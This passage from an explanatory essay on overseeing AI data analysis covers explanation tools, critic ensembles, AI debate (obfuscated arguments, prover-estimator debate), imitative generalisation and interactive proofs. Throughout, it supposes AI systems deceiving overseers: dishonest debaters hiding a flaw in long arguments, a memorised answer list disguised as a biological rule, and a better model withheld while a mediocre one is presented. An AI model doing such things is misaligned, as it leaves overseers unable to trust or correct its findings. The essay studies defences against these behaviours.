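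The second copy can recover the numbers accurately from a description that is wrong. For instance, the two copies could come to use the words "elderly patient" for blood that had been stored for a long time. The second copy would still recover the numbers perfectly, but the description would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful explanations. They found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their case studies by independent methods.

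An overseer could use such a tool on an agent that analyses data, and might learn that the agent had noticed the storage times. That would be a reason to check the storage records. The tool would not work directly on Pleiades, because it cannot write the descriptions.

### Critics

A simpler approach is to ask other AIs to find faults in the analysis. The overseer then needs to know how often each critic is right. Counting the analyses a critic rejects is misleading, because a critic that rejects everything will catch every error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. A critic gets full credit only if it identifies the same error as the expert. The collection also includes arguments that are right that a computer program is faulty but wrong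 about what the fault is.

An overseer could do the same with biomarker analyses by planting errors in some and leaving others sound. Suppose a critic raises a serious objection to 70% of flawed analyses and 20% of sound ones, and passes the rest. If only 10% of analyses are sound, a pass from this critic raises the probability that an analysis is sound to 23%.

Passes from five critics whose mistakes were independent would raise it to 94%, while passes from five copies of one model that all overlook the same errors would leave it at 23%. Real critics fall in between, because developers train many models on similar data. The planted errors would show how often two critics miss the same ones. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes a related safeguard, in which an ensemble of models breaks down the evidence for a scientific claim so that the result depends less on any one model's bias.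 It suggests testing this with experiments in biology and formal mathematics.

### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because each exchange narrows the dispute until it reaches a point the judge can check.

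Debate has worked well when the evidence fits into a few lines. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. People who followed a debate between AIs that had read the story answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. The AIs could quote passages, and the people judging the debate could see which quotations were genuine. Recchia and colleagues warn that debate may do worse on harder problems, especially if the debaters rely on rules of thumb and cannot fully explain their decisions.

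Debate can also settle what is in a large dataset. Suppose one AI claims that a formula classifies 800,000 of a million patients correctly and its opponent disagrees. The first AI must say how many of the correct classifications fall in each half of the data, perhaps 400,000 in each. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent picks that half to divide again. After about 20 divisions a single patient is left, and the judge can check that record by hand. The overseer has to hold the records so that neither AI can alter them. A correct count still doesn't show that the pattern is real, since an artifact would produce the same count.

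Many arguments are harder to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they had met in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, and every step looks plausible. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but can't find it. The dishonest debater may not know which step is wrong either. A judge who accepts arguments in which nobody can find an error will accept false claims, but rejecting all such arguments means rejecting true claims that need long arguments.

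Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover picks a probability it disputes and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the disputed claim until they reach something a human can judge. The estimator only needs to give probabilities that the prover cannot improve on, and doesn't have to locate the error.

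Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 99% probability. If the prover bets at those odds that a particular step is true, it gains 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps and the judge treats them as independent, the conclusion's probability is 37%. The judge can therefore decline to accept the claim even though nobody has found the mistake.

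An honest prover with 100 correct steps would also get only 37% if the estimator could not distinguish its argument from the flawed one. The proof that honesty wins therefore assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. An argument from 100 separate pieces of evidence is stable if any 90 of them would be enough, while a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold is not.

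A pattern known only from vast amounts of data may have no such argument behind it. For example, an AI trained on 50 million medical records might predict strokes from faint combinations of thousands of measurements, and be able to give no better reason than that similar patients tend to have strokes. If a prover breaks that reason into smaller claims, the results are statements such as "this measurement raises the odds by a tenth of a percent", which a doctor can't judge either. With the records, the AIs could settle each statement by dividing the data as before. But if the overseer can't access the records, the debate never reaches a claim that a human can check. Although prover-estimator debate prevents long false arguments from winning, it can't produce a short true argument if none exists.

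The debaters may still suggest a useful test. The overseer can ask both for the easiest observation to make on which their predictions differ. Two AIs that disagree about whether a patient will have a stroke within five years may also disagree about the patient's blood pressure next spring. But they might agree on everything anyone can observe before the stroke, in which case the overseer can only compare how often each has been right in the past.

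### Judging a hypothesis that people can read

A network that fits one hospital's records may extend the pattern to other hospitals in ways no doctor would accept. Doctors have a good sense of which patterns are likely to carry over, but they can't read a million records to find them. In 2020 Christiano proposed a way to combine human judgement with a network's ability to process large amounts of data, called learning the prior, and in 2021 Barnes explained it under the name imitative generalisation.

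The AI searches for a text that would help people predict the data. People judge how plausible the text is by itself. They, or models trained to imitate them, then use the text to make predictions, and a separate calculation measures how well those predictions fit the records. The AI looks for the text with the highest total of

log P(text) + Σ log P(diagnosis | measurements, text)

where the first term is people's judgment of the text and the sum runs over everyone in the data. People then use the winning text for new patients, so their own understanding determines how the pattern extends to cases unlike those in the records.

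Suppose a hospital has blood from 100 people, half of them with Alzheimer's, and the AI proposes two texts. With the first, the reader predicts Alzheimer's from fragment length, on the theory that short fragments come from cells the disease kills. Experts give this a probability of 1 in 1,000. With the second, the reader predicts Alzheimer's from storage time, because the hospital stored the Alzheimer's patients' blood longer. Experts consider this 20 times as likely, at 1 in 50. With either text, the reader is 80% confident in each prediction.

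Fragment length gives the right answer for 80 people and storage time for 78. Each extra correct answer improves the fit by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the two extra answers make the biological text, which uses fragment length, fit 4 × 4 = 16 times better. The storage text started with a lead of 20 to 1, so it still leads by 20/16, or 1.25 to 1.

That is almost a tie, but the texts imply different results at a hospital that stores everyone's blood for the same time. Predictions from fragment length should be correct there about 80% of the time if the biological text is true, and about half the time if the storage text is. If they were correct for 16 of 20 people, the odds would favor the biological text by about 38 to 1. With an unreadable network of the same accuracy, the overseer would have had no hint to vary storage.

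People's judgment of plausibility also prevents the AI from winning by memorising the data. A text that lists the 100 diagnoses fits perfectly, but it is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so nobody should give it a probability above about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The biological text therefore beats it by a factor of more than 200,000, despite its 20 errors. However, an AI could disguise the list as a biological rule with dozens of exceptions, and readers who didn't notice would judge it far too plausible.

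The method also depends on experts having sensible opinions about the texts. No theory predicted a link between fragment length and Alzheimer's, so one expert might give the biological text a probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. The biological text leads by 8 to 1 with the first figure but trails by 125 to 1 with the second. The comparison also leaves out any explanation the AI never proposed, such as a technician who handled most of the patients' samples.

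The problem is harder when no readable text fits well. If a network classifies 95 of the 100 people correctly and the best readable text only 80, the text leaves out much of what the network has learned. Christiano expected that a good text would often be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI assistants or debates to judge it. An obfuscated argument could then mislead them about the text, as it could about the original claim. The fragment-length formula avoids this because it has only 11 measures, but other patterns may not reduce to something so short.

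### Checking a learner with less data than it used

An overseer may have far less data than the AI but can still check the accuracy of a single frozen model, since 1,000 random cases are enough to measure it to within about four percentage points. A claim that no better model exists is harder to check. An AI might report that no blood test of a certain type can predict Alzheimer's better than age does, or it might present a mediocre model as its best and withhold a better one. To refute either claim directly, the overseer would have to search for the better model, which could take as much data as the AI had.

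In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied how a verifier with a small random sample can check a model by questioning an untrusted prover that has more data. The verifier should accept a model if it is close to the best in a given family and reject it if it is not, however the prover behaves.

An AI can save its overseer work by pointing out evidence that is easy to check. Suppose it recommends a cut-off of 50 on a medical test, calling everyone who scores higher ill, and this is wrong for 20% of people. To show that no other cut-off is much better, it points out that 10% of people are ill but score below 40, and another 10% are healthy but score above 60. Any cut-off of 40 or more misses the whole first group, and any cut-off below 40 wrongly flags the whole second group. So every cut-off is wrong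 for at least 10% of people, and the recommended one makes at most twice as many errors as the best. The overseer can check the size of each group to within about three percentage points by testing 400 random people, without trying any other cut-offs.

A single cut-off is easy to learn, but the more cut-offs a rule has, the more data checking saves compared with learning. For a family of rules with d separate cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the data needed for learning grows in proportion to d, while the data needed for checking grows roughly as the square root of d. When d is 10,000, its square root is only 100. But the checking procedure has large constants, so it would not save data on small problems.

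They also considered a prover that can choose which cases to examine, like an AI that runs a robotic laboratory and can test any combination of genes. The verifier sees only random cases, but it can still check the result for rules built from a small number of simple patterns, even though learning such a rule from random cases alone may be impractical. A verifier like this can hide questions with known answers among the others. If the AI answers 5% of the questions falsely and the verifier secretly knows the answers to 100 of them, the AI has only a 0.6% chance of escaping detection.

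Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some families of rules, checking takes almost as much data as learning. The families where they found savings are much simpler than a network like Pleiades. Like the guarantee for held-out data, the proofs apply only to data from the same source as the verifier's sample, so the verifier could still accept a rule that detects storage time.
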